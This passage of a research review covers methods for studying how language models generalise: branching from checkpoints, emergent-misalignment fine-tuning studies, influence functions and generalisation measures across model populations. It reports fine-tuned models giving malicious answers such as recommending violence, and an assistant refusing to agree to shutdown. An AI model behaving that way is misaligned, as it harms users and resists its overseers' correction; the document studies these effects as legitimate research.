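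Marosi and Antal then restored the missing targets at various checkpoints and counted the tokens each model needed to reach a fixed level of skill. They compared this count with the number a model of the same size needs when it starts from random weights. Models trained from the most advanced checkpoint of each chess run needed less than 1% as many tokens, excluding 50 preparatory steps that rebuild the optimiser's state, a set of running averages that control the size of each weight change. With those steps included, the figure was 3.1–7.5%. Anyone who branches from a checkpoint published without its optimiser state has a similar overhead.

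A well-trained model might learn anything faster, so as a control Marosi and Antal taught the same checkpoints an artificial rule that scrambled the labels of the correct moves in a fixed way. Models starting from random weights needed almost the same number of tokens to learn either rule. The checkpoints needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one, so much of the saving was specific to the real skill.

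The reason may be that the chess models had learned from the rest of the games which replies were good, so the restored targets mainly taught them to avoid illegal ones. A 64-million-parameter model trained without the targets gave about half its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check. However, the legal reply it rated most probable was the move actually played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance.

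The cost fell as the source model improved. Marosi and Antal predicted the cost from a reference model of the same size that had been trained on the skill's targets and had the same held-out loss on other text. In chess and web text, the cost fell about tenfold for each unit by which the reference model's log odds of success exceeded those of the required level. For example, a required level of 0.6 has log odds of 0.41, and a reference model score of 0.8 has log odds of 1.39. The difference is about one unit, so the cost should be about a tenth of what it would be if the reference model scored 0.6. For molecular strings, the cost fell about fourfold per unit.

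The source model's score was a poor predictor of how much training it would need to acquire the withheld skill. Among models that scored close to the minimum on that skill, the score ranked only 53% of pairs correctly, compared with 85% for the prediction from the reference model. A low test score alone therefore does not show that a model is far from acquiring a skill.

Marosi and Antal trained two 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, withholding the names of countries' capitals from the training targets. When they restored the targets at the last three checkpoints, one run reached the required level with 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens needed from random weights, and the other with 22%, 12% and 1.1%. Neither run reached that level from three earlier checkpoints in the time allowed.

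They also removed 97% of the material on the programming language Rust from another 7-billion-parameter model's data. This model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for an unfiltered model. It then closed half the gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. This figure understates the data needed, because it excludes the Rust tokens that the filtered model had already read. Including them raises the share to 28%.

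The experiments also show that a checkpoint's history can affect how quickly it learns. Marosi and Antal compared chess models that had never been trained on replies to check with models that had learned the skill and then lost it through further training or deliberate unlearning. Starting from the same probability of a legal move, the first group needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire the skill. An outsider who tested only the models' current performance could easily miss this difference.

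Branches from one checkpoint are also not independent samples. In a test on small chess models, Marosi and Antal isolated the weight change produced by the restored targets and added it to other checkpoints without any training. This raised the probability of legal replies from about 0.35 to above 0.6 at later checkpoints of the same run, but did not help in a run with another seed. They therefore count each original training run as one unit and treat its branches as repeated measurements. By this standard, the main chess experiments had three original runs at each of four model sizes, the experiment on capitals had two, and the Rust experiment had one.

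### Fine-tuning on a narrow task

Researchers can also take a finished model, fine-tune it on a narrow task and test it on unrelated ones. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o and several open models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes their dataset as 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that contained security flaws. The fine-tuned GPT-4o then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it recommended violence as a way to make money quickly.

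The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. In most such studies, another language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold is meant to exclude gibberish.

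Betley and colleagues used two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code as such was not the cause. In the other control, the answers contained the same flawed code, but the user asked for it for educational purposes. This removed most of the effect, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes. The model must therefore have generalised from the apparent intent behind the code as well as the code itself. However, a later study of open models found some misalignment even with the educational framing.

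Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, reproduced the result and extended it to eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. For each domain they generated 6,000 questions with correct and incorrect answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o with three seeds. Only the incorrect answers led to broad misalignment. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers. Because a reward is only a number, that model could not have copied its wider misbehaviour from text written by another model.

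Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment in much smaller open models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and adds a trainable low-rank matrix to some of its layers. A single rank-1 adapter, the product of one column of numbers and one row, was enough to cause the misalignment. Such a small change probably draws on behaviour that the model had largely learned already, much as the chess models had learned to rank replies to check.

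Later replications have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 code examples, using two seeds. They defined the effect as the difference in alignment, on a ten-point scale, between versions trained on secure and insecure code. The table shows the five models for which at least one seed produced a significant effect (marked with an asterisk).

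| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Schreiber and Goldstein would have counted three of the five as unaffected if they had run only the first seed. Even two seeds capture only the random variation from fine-tuning, because both runs start from the same pretrained weights.

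Schreiber and Goldstein also report a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the strength of the effect. Unlike the comparison of secure with insecure code, this comparison is observational, and the models also differ in their data and post-training. The training data clearly matter too, because reckless medical advice produced misalignment in all 12 models, including the small ones. Some of that misalignment may not be emergent, since the test questions also dealt with safety and harm. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six models with 8 or 9 billion parameters was clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18%, after fine-tuning on similar harmful advice mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat.

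Emergent misalignment now looks less mysterious. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) measured how far each test prompt lay from the fine-tuning prompts in the original model's internal activations. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful on closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original models showed almost no such relation. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer with the best correlation, so single answers are probably harder to predict. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) predicted 20–50% of the variation in scores across prompts from activations before fine-tuning.

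The format of fine-tuning data also affects misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. A study that compares two fine-tuning datasets can therefore mistake an effect of format for an effect of content.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a similar problem in their own experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore its alignment, and another round of risky advice did not make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were of similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and more risky advice could make the model misaligned again. Rao and colleagues did not test the setting in which Wang and colleagues had reported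 full recovery after 200 benign examples.

The choice of test questions limits the conclusion as well. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT models fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour gave misaligned answers to only 0.1% of the standard questions, but still misbehaved occasionally when the prompt resembled the original coding data. A single misalignment rate can also hide differences in the kind of misbehaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 datasets, for eight behaviours such as deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate often differed greatly in which behaviours had become worse. These differences are less certain for individual models, because each combination of model and dataset had only one seed.

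None of these experiments can show which part of pretraining makes a model susceptible, because that requires comparing models with different pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that one group compared four sets of pretraining data and found the effect with all of them.

### Tracing an output to training documents

Researchers can also work backwards from a model's behaviour to the documents that may have produced it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that control emergent misalignment in four open models, then searched a million web documents for text related to those features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. This shows what the features represent, but not that removing those stories from pretraining would prevent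 emergent misalignment.

Influence functions address that kind of question more directly. They estimate how a model would change if its training data contained one more copy of a document. Suppose training has found the weights θ* with the lowest average loss over N documents. If one document z gets a small extra weight ε in the objective, the best weights shift at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

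Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the document's loss rises fastest. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The weights move further where the loss is flatter. If f is the log probability of some output, the document's influence on it is

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^T H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

Adding one copy of the document corresponds to ε = 1/N. A positive influence means that the extra copy makes the output more likely.

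A model with a single weight shows how the estimate works. Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss is half the squared distance from the weight, so the best weight is the mean, 3. The Hessian is 1. If the number 7 is added, its gradient is 3 − 7 = −4, and the formula gives a rise in the weight of 4/4 = 1. The actual rise is 0.8, because the new mean is 3.8. The results differ because the formula extrapolates linearly from the effect of a small change in the data. In this example, the approximation becomes more accurate as the dataset grows.

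Large networks pose a harder problem. For 52 billion weights, the Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible with an approximation called EK-FAC. They replaced the Hessian with a related matrix that is easier to invert, and treated each layer separately. Within a layer, they approximated the matrix by combining two much smaller ones, A for the layer's inputs and S for the gradients at its outputs:

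$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad (A \otimes S)^{-1} = A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}.$$

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has a trillion entries, while A and S have a million each. EK-FAC then corrects the eigenvalues of this approximation using the network's gradients.

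Calculating gradients for the whole training corpus would still take about as much computation as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues therefore searched a sample, usually at least 10 million sequences, and compared each sequence with many outputs at once.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" estimates how individual training sequences influenced the outputs of four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. No single sequence accounted for any of the outputs examined, but in the 22-billion-parameter model the top 1% of sequences supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence. The larger models also seemed to generalise more abstractly. When an AI assistant refused to agree to being shut down, the most influential texts for the smallest model merely shared words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing", while those for the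 largest included a story about a spaceship's computer pleading with its crew to stay. But influence nearly vanished when key phrases appeared in the opposite order, which suggests that some of this learning depended on the order of the phrases.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the method to ask whether models reason by recalling answers. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones.

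For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though many answers to intermediate steps appeared elsewhere in the sample. Documents that influenced one mathematical question tended to influence others of the same type, and many showed the method in code or formulas. For questions about the slope of a line, the larger model's top 100 documents always included an explanation of how to calculate it. This supports the view that the models learned a procedure, at least for these simple tasks.

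The main alternative explanation is that the sample missed the documents that matter most. It contained about 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data, and may have missed rare documents with worked answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such elementary arithmetic, and superficially similar questions that required no reasoning mostly did not show the same pattern of shared influence. However, they cannot rule out this explanation without searching the rest of the pretraining data.

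It is also unclear how well the estimates match the effect of changing the data. Retraining a large model without one document is too expensive, so Grosse and colleagues checked their method against a more limited target: how the finished model would change if it gave one document more weight while staying close to its current weights and outputs. In tests on small networks and the 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC matched this target about as well as a much slower method. A document that changed the course of training early on could still have effects that both calculations miss. Ruis and colleagues did retrain a 7-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning documents that the method rated as influential, and its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random. This test does not directly validate the rankings of pretraining documents.

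Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues also calculated influence only through the feed-forward layers, leaving out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that this restriction reduced an accuracy score for the estimates from 0.612 to 0.523 in a model with about 1.6 million parameters. The paper also extends influence functions to models that were pretrained and then fine-tuned. The two earlier groups traced the outputs of fine-tuned assistants only to pretraining documents, so their rankings cannot measure how much the fine-tuning data contributed.

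## Training many small models to test measures of generalisation

Experiments on a released checkpoint cannot show how its architecture or early training affects generalisation, so researchers have to train networks from scratch to study these factors. Thousands of training runs are practical only if the networks are small. Most of the best-known studies use image classifiers.

### The argument for controlled populations

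Researchers can test a measure of generalisation, such as a norm of a network's weights, by training many networks on the same data, varying only a few hyperparameters, and checking whether the measure ranks the networks by generalisation gap. If it does, undisclosed differences in data or tuning effort cannot explain the result, as they could with published models. The measure may then be a cause of good generalisation, or at least closely tied to one. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) used this argument as the basis for the first large study of this kind.

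They also considered two tests that are more direct. One is to prove a bound that links the measure to the gap, but almost all existing bounds are too loose to be informative about real networks. The other is to add the measure to the training objective as a penalty and see whether generalisation improves. A negative result would be weak evidence against the measure, because the penalty might make training harder, or ordinary training might already keep the measure low.

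The argument assumes that only the chosen factors vary, which is hard to arrange. Networks trained for the same number of steps do not all fit the training data equally well, and Jiang and colleagues noticed that the training loss itself could then predict generalisation. They therefore stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01. The small differences in loss that remained still had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the generalisation gap. The researchers also did not use data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), because networks trained with it often could not reach the required loss.

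The differences between the models must also resemble those that matter in practice. Jiang and colleagues warn against artificial sets of models, such as those trained on random labels. Loftus's two experiments illustrate the danger, since α predicted accuracy almost perfectly when the level of label noise varied but poorly when ordinary hyperparameters did.

The hardest premise to defend is that a measure influences test error and is not just a side effect of training. Researchers cannot set a norm or a sharpness to any value they like, as they can a learning rate. Raising the learning rate might change both the norm and the test error without the norm affecting the error. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that assign an input x to one of two classes by the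 sign of w·x, where w is a list of weights. Doubling w changes no prediction, so the norm of w cannot affect the error. But training picks the shortest w that satisfies y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example, where y is the label, +1 or −1. A short w therefore indicates a wide margin between the classes, and a valid bound connects a small norm with a small error. The norm is small because the data are well separated, so it can predict error across many datasets, but rescaling the weights after training would break the connection.

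### About 40 measures on thousands of networks

Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size (the number of examples in each training step), dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with each combination and discarded the under 5% of networks that did not reach the required loss. Five repetitions and a further set trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

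They first calculated Kendall's rank correlation between each measure and the generalisation gap across all the networks. This coefficient can be misleading, because a measure that reflected only depth, and ranked networks of equal depth at random, would score 0.362. They therefore also calculated the coefficient within groups of networks that differed in a single hyperparameter, averaged the results for each hyperparameter, and then averaged over all seven hyperparameters. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 by this second method.

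Their third score is an attempt to separate cause from correlation. For each pair of networks, let V_μ record which one has the higher measure and V_g which one has the larger gap. Let U_S stand for the pair's settings on a set S of hyperparameters. The score is

$$\mathcal{K}(\mu) = \min_{|S|\le 2}\frac{I(V_\mu; V_g \mid U_S)}{H(V_g \mid U_S)}.$$

The denominator H is the uncertainty about which network has the larger gap when the settings in S are known. The numerator I, the conditional mutual information, is the amount by which knowing the measure reduces that uncertainty. If a hyperparameter alone produced the correlation, the measure should add no information once that hyperparameter is known, and the minimum would be zero. If both orders are equally common, a measure that orders every pair correctly scores 1, one that orders 75% of pairs correctly scores 0.19, and one that orders half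 correctly scores 0.

The table shows selected results. A positive correlation means that networks with a higher value of the measure tended to have a larger gap, as theory predicts for all of these measures. The last row is a benchmark made by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points to the true gap.

| Measure | Overall correlation | Average by hyperparameter | Conditional score |
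|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.022 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.024 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.033 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.000 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.013 |
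| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.036 |
| True gap with noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.164 |

Sharpness predicted generalisation best. To measure it, Jiang and colleagues searched for the largest change to the weights that kept training error at or below 10% even in the worst direction. A network is sharp if only a small change is possible. In the most successful version, how much each weight can change depends on its size. This measure outperformed the noisy version of the true gap, as Jiang and colleagues point out, but only on the average by hyperparameter. Its overall correlation was much lower, and its conditional score was only a third as high.

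The spectral bound, which multiplies the spectral norms of the layers, correlated negatively with the generalisation gap for every hyperparameter, when it should have correlated positively. The correlation was −0.908 when only depth varied, because deeper networks had a higher bound and a smaller gap. Similarly, more dropout usually reduced the gap but increased several norms, although higher norms are supposed to indicate overfitting.

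The spectral bound ranked networks backwards but had the highest conditional score of the norm-based measures in the table. The score ignores direction, so a measure that consistently ranks networks backwards scores as well as one that consistently ranks them correctly. Much of the bound's information came from depth, since its score was above 0.2 when one other hyperparameter was known but 0.08 when depth was known.

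The conditional test is weaker evidence of causation than its design suggests. Jiang and colleagues assume that hyperparameters affect generalisation only through some measurable property of the network. They also hold at most two hyperparameters fixed at a time, and Dziugaite and colleagues object that a correlation produced by three or more could survive the test. Fixing all seven would not help, because the settings would then determine which network has the larger generalisation gap, leaving nothing for a measure to explain. Jiang and colleagues describe their averaged correlation as only a small step towards finding causes, and the same caution applies to the conditional test.

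### Performance in the worst case

Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a theory of generalisation should hold in every setting within its intended scope, so they judged measures by their worst result rather than their average. A measure that is right in 95 comparisons and always wrong in another five has an average error of only 5%, but as a theory it is mistaken about the changes tested in those five.

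They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training-set size, using ten seeds for each, and discarded 300 of the 10,000 runs because they did not fit the training data well enough. An "environment" is a pair of combinations that differ in one factor, such as a depth of two blocks of layers versus three. Ten seeds per combination give 100 pairs of networks in each environment. A measure's error is the share of these pairs for which it wrongly predicts which network has the larger generalisation gap, with more weight on pairs whose gaps differ clearly.

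They excluded pairs whose gaps were too close to tell apart. With 10,000 test images, their rule requires a difference of about 2 percentage points. This removed most of the comparisons between widths, leaving only 328 of 4,000 environments. The networks already had far more capacity than they needed, so making them wider hardly changed the gap. Jiang and colleagues did not filter their comparisons this way, so some of the weak correlations they found for width may reflect noise.

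Every one of the 24 measures had at least one environment in which it was wrong for all the pairs that counted. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would reduce the gap, but some bounds based on Frobenius norms occasionally rose with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. Many measures were wrong about depth in most environments. A few PAC-Bayes measures did best on depth. These are related to sharpness but use random changes to the weights instead of the worst possible change. One of them failed almost only on CIFAR-10. On SVHN alone, the path norm was right in every depth environment.

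Dziugaite and colleagues do not reject a measure for a single failure among so many environments, which would be harsh. They accept that useful theories have a limited scope and use the failures to find its limits. They also found that many measures carried some information about the size of the gap. A single straight line, fitted for all environments, predicted the gap from such a measure with a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the same value.

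The two studies disagree about depth. Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.934 between the path norm and the generalisation gap when only depth varied. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Dziugaite and colleagues, no measure did much better than chance for depth, even on average. The architectures were similar, but most of Jiang and colleagues' networks had dropout, none of Dziugaite and colleagues' did, and the hyperparameter ranges differed. A controlled population removes confounders among its networks, but the results may still depend on settings that all the networks share.

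### The contest of 2020

Researchers could also choose or adjust a measure after seeing how it performs on a given set of networks. To guard against this, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (*NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, 2020) organised a contest that used networks the participants could not see. Participants submitted programs that take a trained network and its training data and return a number, which should be higher for networks with a larger gap. The organisers ran the programs on their own servers and ranked them by a version of the conditional score.

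The contest had eight tasks, each with its own grid of hyperparameters. Two were public, two were used for a leaderboard during the contest, and four decided the result. The images ranged from house numbers to flowers and pets. The organisers trained all the networks to nearly perfect training accuracy or a fixed training loss. They chose architectures in which two networks of the same design could still differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy.

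The winning entry, which Natekar and Sharma (2020) describe in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, multiplies two quantities. The first, the Davies–Bouldin index, compares how widely a layer's outputs spread within each class with how far apart the classes are. For the second, Natekar and Sharma averaged pairs of training images from the same class, pixel by pixel, and counted how often the network misclassified the blend. A network that has memorised individual images should do worse on these blends. Unlike α, both quantities require training data, but 1% of the training set was enough for a reasonable estimate.

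The winner scored 44.0, 12.6, 9.2 and 25.9 out of 100 on the four final tasks, and zero on the public CIFAR-10 task. The final task on which it scored 25.9 also used CIFAR-10, so the images alone do not explain the zero. Architecture may be part of the reason, because the two lowest of its eight scores both came from networks that resemble VGG. A sharpness measure from the study by Jiang and colleagues scored 1.8 on the public CIFAR-10 task, but only 15.9 on the public SVHN task, where the winner scored about 32.

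Natekar and Sharma also report scores for two other measures, both based on how far altered training images lie from the boundary between classes. These averaged 35.0 and 38.9 on the leaderboard tasks, ahead of the eventual winner's 23.9, but only 9.3 and 13.9 on the final tasks, where the winner averaged 22.9. All eight tasks used small image classifiers without skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past it), so a modest change of dataset and architecture was enough to move the winner from last of the three to first.

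### Simpson's paradox

Pooling networks of different designs can also reverse a trend. For example, three shallow networks might have values of 1, 2 and 3 on some measure and test accuracies of 80%, 79% and 78%, while three deep networks have values of 4, 5 and 6 and accuracies of 90%, 89% and 88%. Within each group, accuracy falls by one percentage point for each unit of the measure, and the rank correlation is −1. But a straight line fitted to all six networks rises by about 2.3 points per unit. Of the 15 pairs of networks, nine combine a shallow network with a deep one, and in each of these the network with the higher value is more accurate. In the other six pairs, the network with the higher value is less accurate, so the pooled rank correlation is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2.

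Both trends are real, and which one to use depends on the decision. An engineer tuning other settings at a fixed depth should prefer a low value of the measure, but someone choosing between two networks of unknown depth would do better to pick the one with the higher value. Neither trend shows that changing the measure would change the accuracy.

The averaging method of Jiang and colleagues gives yet another answer. If the networks within each group differ only in weight decay, the measure's correlation with accuracy is −1 when weight decay varies and +1 when depth varies, which average to zero. A measure that works perfectly at a fixed depth would then look useless.

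Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found this kind of reversal in the contest's public networks. They examined 96 VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 networks of stacked dense layers trained on SVHN. They divided these into groups of equal depth in which mainly the batch size, dropout and weight decay varied. The table shows each measure's average rank correlation with test accuracy within the groups. Lower values of all these measures should mean better networks, according to the theories behind them, so the coefficients should be negative.

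| Measure | VGG-like networks (6 groups) | Dense-layer networks (4 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Log spectral norm | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Log Frobenius norm | 0.07 | −0.57 |
| Average α | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| Weighted alpha | 0.11 | −0.53 |

Within every group, better networks tended to have a higher spectral norm, contrary to theory, and a lower α, in line with theory. Both trends reversed when Martin and Mahoney pooled the dense-layer networks, but not when they pooled the VGG-like networks.

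Martin and Mahoney conclude that norms capture large changes in architecture, such as depth, and that α captures finer differences in training. The weighted alpha combines α with the spectral norm, and they suggest this corrects the paradox and probably explains the measure's success with published models. Their figures support this only for the dense-layer networks. In five of the six VGG-like groups, the weighted alpha's correlation with accuracy was between −0.06 and 0.10. In the sixth it was 0.70, which is strong but in the wrong direction. The plain average of α did better than the weighted version in both sets.

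The results for α need some caution too. Its strongest correlation, −0.87, comes from a group of only six networks. The networks also differed in how well they fit their training data, and in most of the VGG-like groups, test accuracy dropped as training accuracy approached 100%. Training accuracy alone accounted for 78% of the variation in test accuracy in one VGG-like group and 83% in one dense-layer group, but much less in most others. α may therefore partly reflect how far training went.

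These findings suggest a possible reason why α gave consistent results here but performed weakly in Loftus's hyperparameter experiment. Loftus pooled networks of different widths and depths, which could have hidden a trend that holds at each depth. Separate results for each depth would show whether this happened.

### Learning a predictor from a collection

Researchers can train a second model to identify which features of the weights correlate with high accuracy, instead of proposing a measure and testing it. This requires a large collection of trained networks, often called a model zoo. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes such collections as the foundation of a field that treats the weights of trained networks as data.

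Unterthiner and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained 120,000 small convolutional networks on four image datasets. Their predictors used only simple statistics of the weights and reached an R² above 0.98 for test accuracy. No single measure in the studies above came close, but the tasks differ. A fitted predictor can use any regularity in its collection of networks, including one unrelated to why networks generalise. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) notes that weight statistics from earlier collections predicted both hyperparameters and performance. A predictor could therefore infer a network's learning rate from its weights and estimate its accuracy from how well that learning rate usually works. Its predictions would be excellent inside the collection but fail wherever the best learning rate was different.

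Performance on other kinds of network is therefore a better test of whether the predictor has learned something general. Unterthiner and colleagues applied a predictor trained on very small networks to large ResNets and report that it ranked them "fairly well". This is encouraging, because the two kinds of network differ greatly in size and design. But it is a weaker result than the R² of 0.98, because a predictor can rank networks correctly while predicting their accuracy badly.

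Later researchers have built more varied collections, partly for this reason. *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning* (2025) extends an existing method so that it can learn from several kinds of network at once. The study uses 4,000 small convolutional networks and 3,000 ResNets, and tests the method on models from both inside and outside its training collections. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) deliberately includes badly trained networks, which are rarely published. In that collection, simple weight statistics only partly predicted the curvature of the loss around a network's weights and the similarity between networks' internal representations. The earlier result concerned accuracy, so this one does not contradict it, but it suggests that a few statistics do not capture everything relevant about a network.

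### What image classifiers leave out

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were relatively small and unlike those in production, and that they tested only convolutional classifiers on two image datasets. They judged measures by how well they predicted the generalisation gap, but a language model trained in a single pass has hardly any gap to predict. Some of the measures would also need new definitions. For example, the successful version of sharpness depends on how far the weights can move before training error reaches 10%, but a language model's error in predicting the next token of ordinary text is already far above 10% before its weights are changed.

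The architectures differ as well. Dziugaite and colleagues left out skip connections because it was unclear whether many of the bounds apply to networks that have them, and the contest's organisers did so to keep the networks simple. Transformers, the architecture of nearly all large language models, use skip connections throughout. Width had almost no effect on the gap in Dziugaite and colleagues' networks, while making a language model larger usually lowers its held-out loss. A measure that didn't account for size could therefore do well on their networks but would leave out one of the main influences on a language model's held-out loss.

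The image studies also provide little evidence about the effects of training data. Dziugaite and colleagues varied the amount of data and switched between two datasets, but developers of language models also decide which sources to mix, how often to repeat them and what to add in post-training. None of the image studies tested performance under distribution shift.

Yang and colleagues found similar reversals among their translation models, so Simpson's paradox is not limited to image classifiers. A study of language models could be misleading in the same way if it reports only a pooled correlation.

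## Open model suites and repeated training runs

For language models, the closest equivalent of a controlled population is usually a model suite, a published family of models that one developer trained at several sizes using the same recipe. Many suites include intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can also compare models of different sizes at the same point in training.

### What Pythia holds constant

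*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the most widely used suites, designed for research rather than performance. The suite has eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, with the same batches in the same order. Each has 154 public checkpoints: the untrained network, ten from the first 512 steps, and one for every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A published tool reconstructs the exact contents of every batch.

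Knowing the order of the training data makes new experiments possible. Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's position in training made no difference to how likely a model was to memorise it. They also repeated the last 7% or 21% of training from earlier checkpoints, with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less bias on a gender-bias test.

The Pythia models differ in more than size. The learning rate falls from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the largest. The shape also varies, with 24 layers in the 410-million-parameter model and only 16 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Because every model is trained on the same amount of text, the smallest has about 4,300 training tokens per parameter and the largest about 25. Biderman and colleagues also used the same batch size for every model, which is four to eight times what is usual for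 models below a billion parameters. A trend across Pythia therefore shows the effect of size under this recipe, and a recipe tuned separately for each size might produce a different trend. Sharing a recipe does not seem to have hurt performance much, since the models perform about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same size.

Pythia includes two sets of models, one trained on the Pile and the other on a version with near-duplicate documents removed. Removing duplicates had no clear benefit. However, the filtered text has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times, while the others saw slightly less than one full pass of their data. Each set also has only one run per model size, so random variation could hide a small effect or look like one.

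### Newer open releases

Olmicro, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is the newest suite in the OLMo line. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, presents it as Pythia's approach applied to a newer generation of models. Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so it is of little use for studying how models acquire the abilities MMLU measures. Olmicro has five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints in total. Ai2 also publishes the training data, code, logs, evaluation results and some shorter experiments on architecture.

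Unlike Pythia, Olmicro uses more pretraining data for larger models, from 423 billion tokens for the smallest to 5.07 trillion for the largest, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 tokens per parameter. A comparison of the finished models therefore mixes the effect of size with the effect of more data. Researchers can instead compare checkpoints that have seen equal amounts of text, but the larger model will still be partway through its training schedule when the smaller one has finished. Olmicro also has a different architecture, in which four-fifths of the layers are recurrent, carrying a running summary of the text forward, and only one-fifth use full attention. Researchers may therefore need to retest findings about attention in Pythia before applying them to Olmicro.

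The larger OLMo models belong to Olmo 3, which came out in November 2025 and was updated to Olmo 3.1 that December. Ettinger and colleagues released every training stage with it, so users can trace the models back to their training data. DataDecide, an earlier suite from the institute, varies both pretraining data and model size, mainly to test how well results from small models predict those of larger ones.

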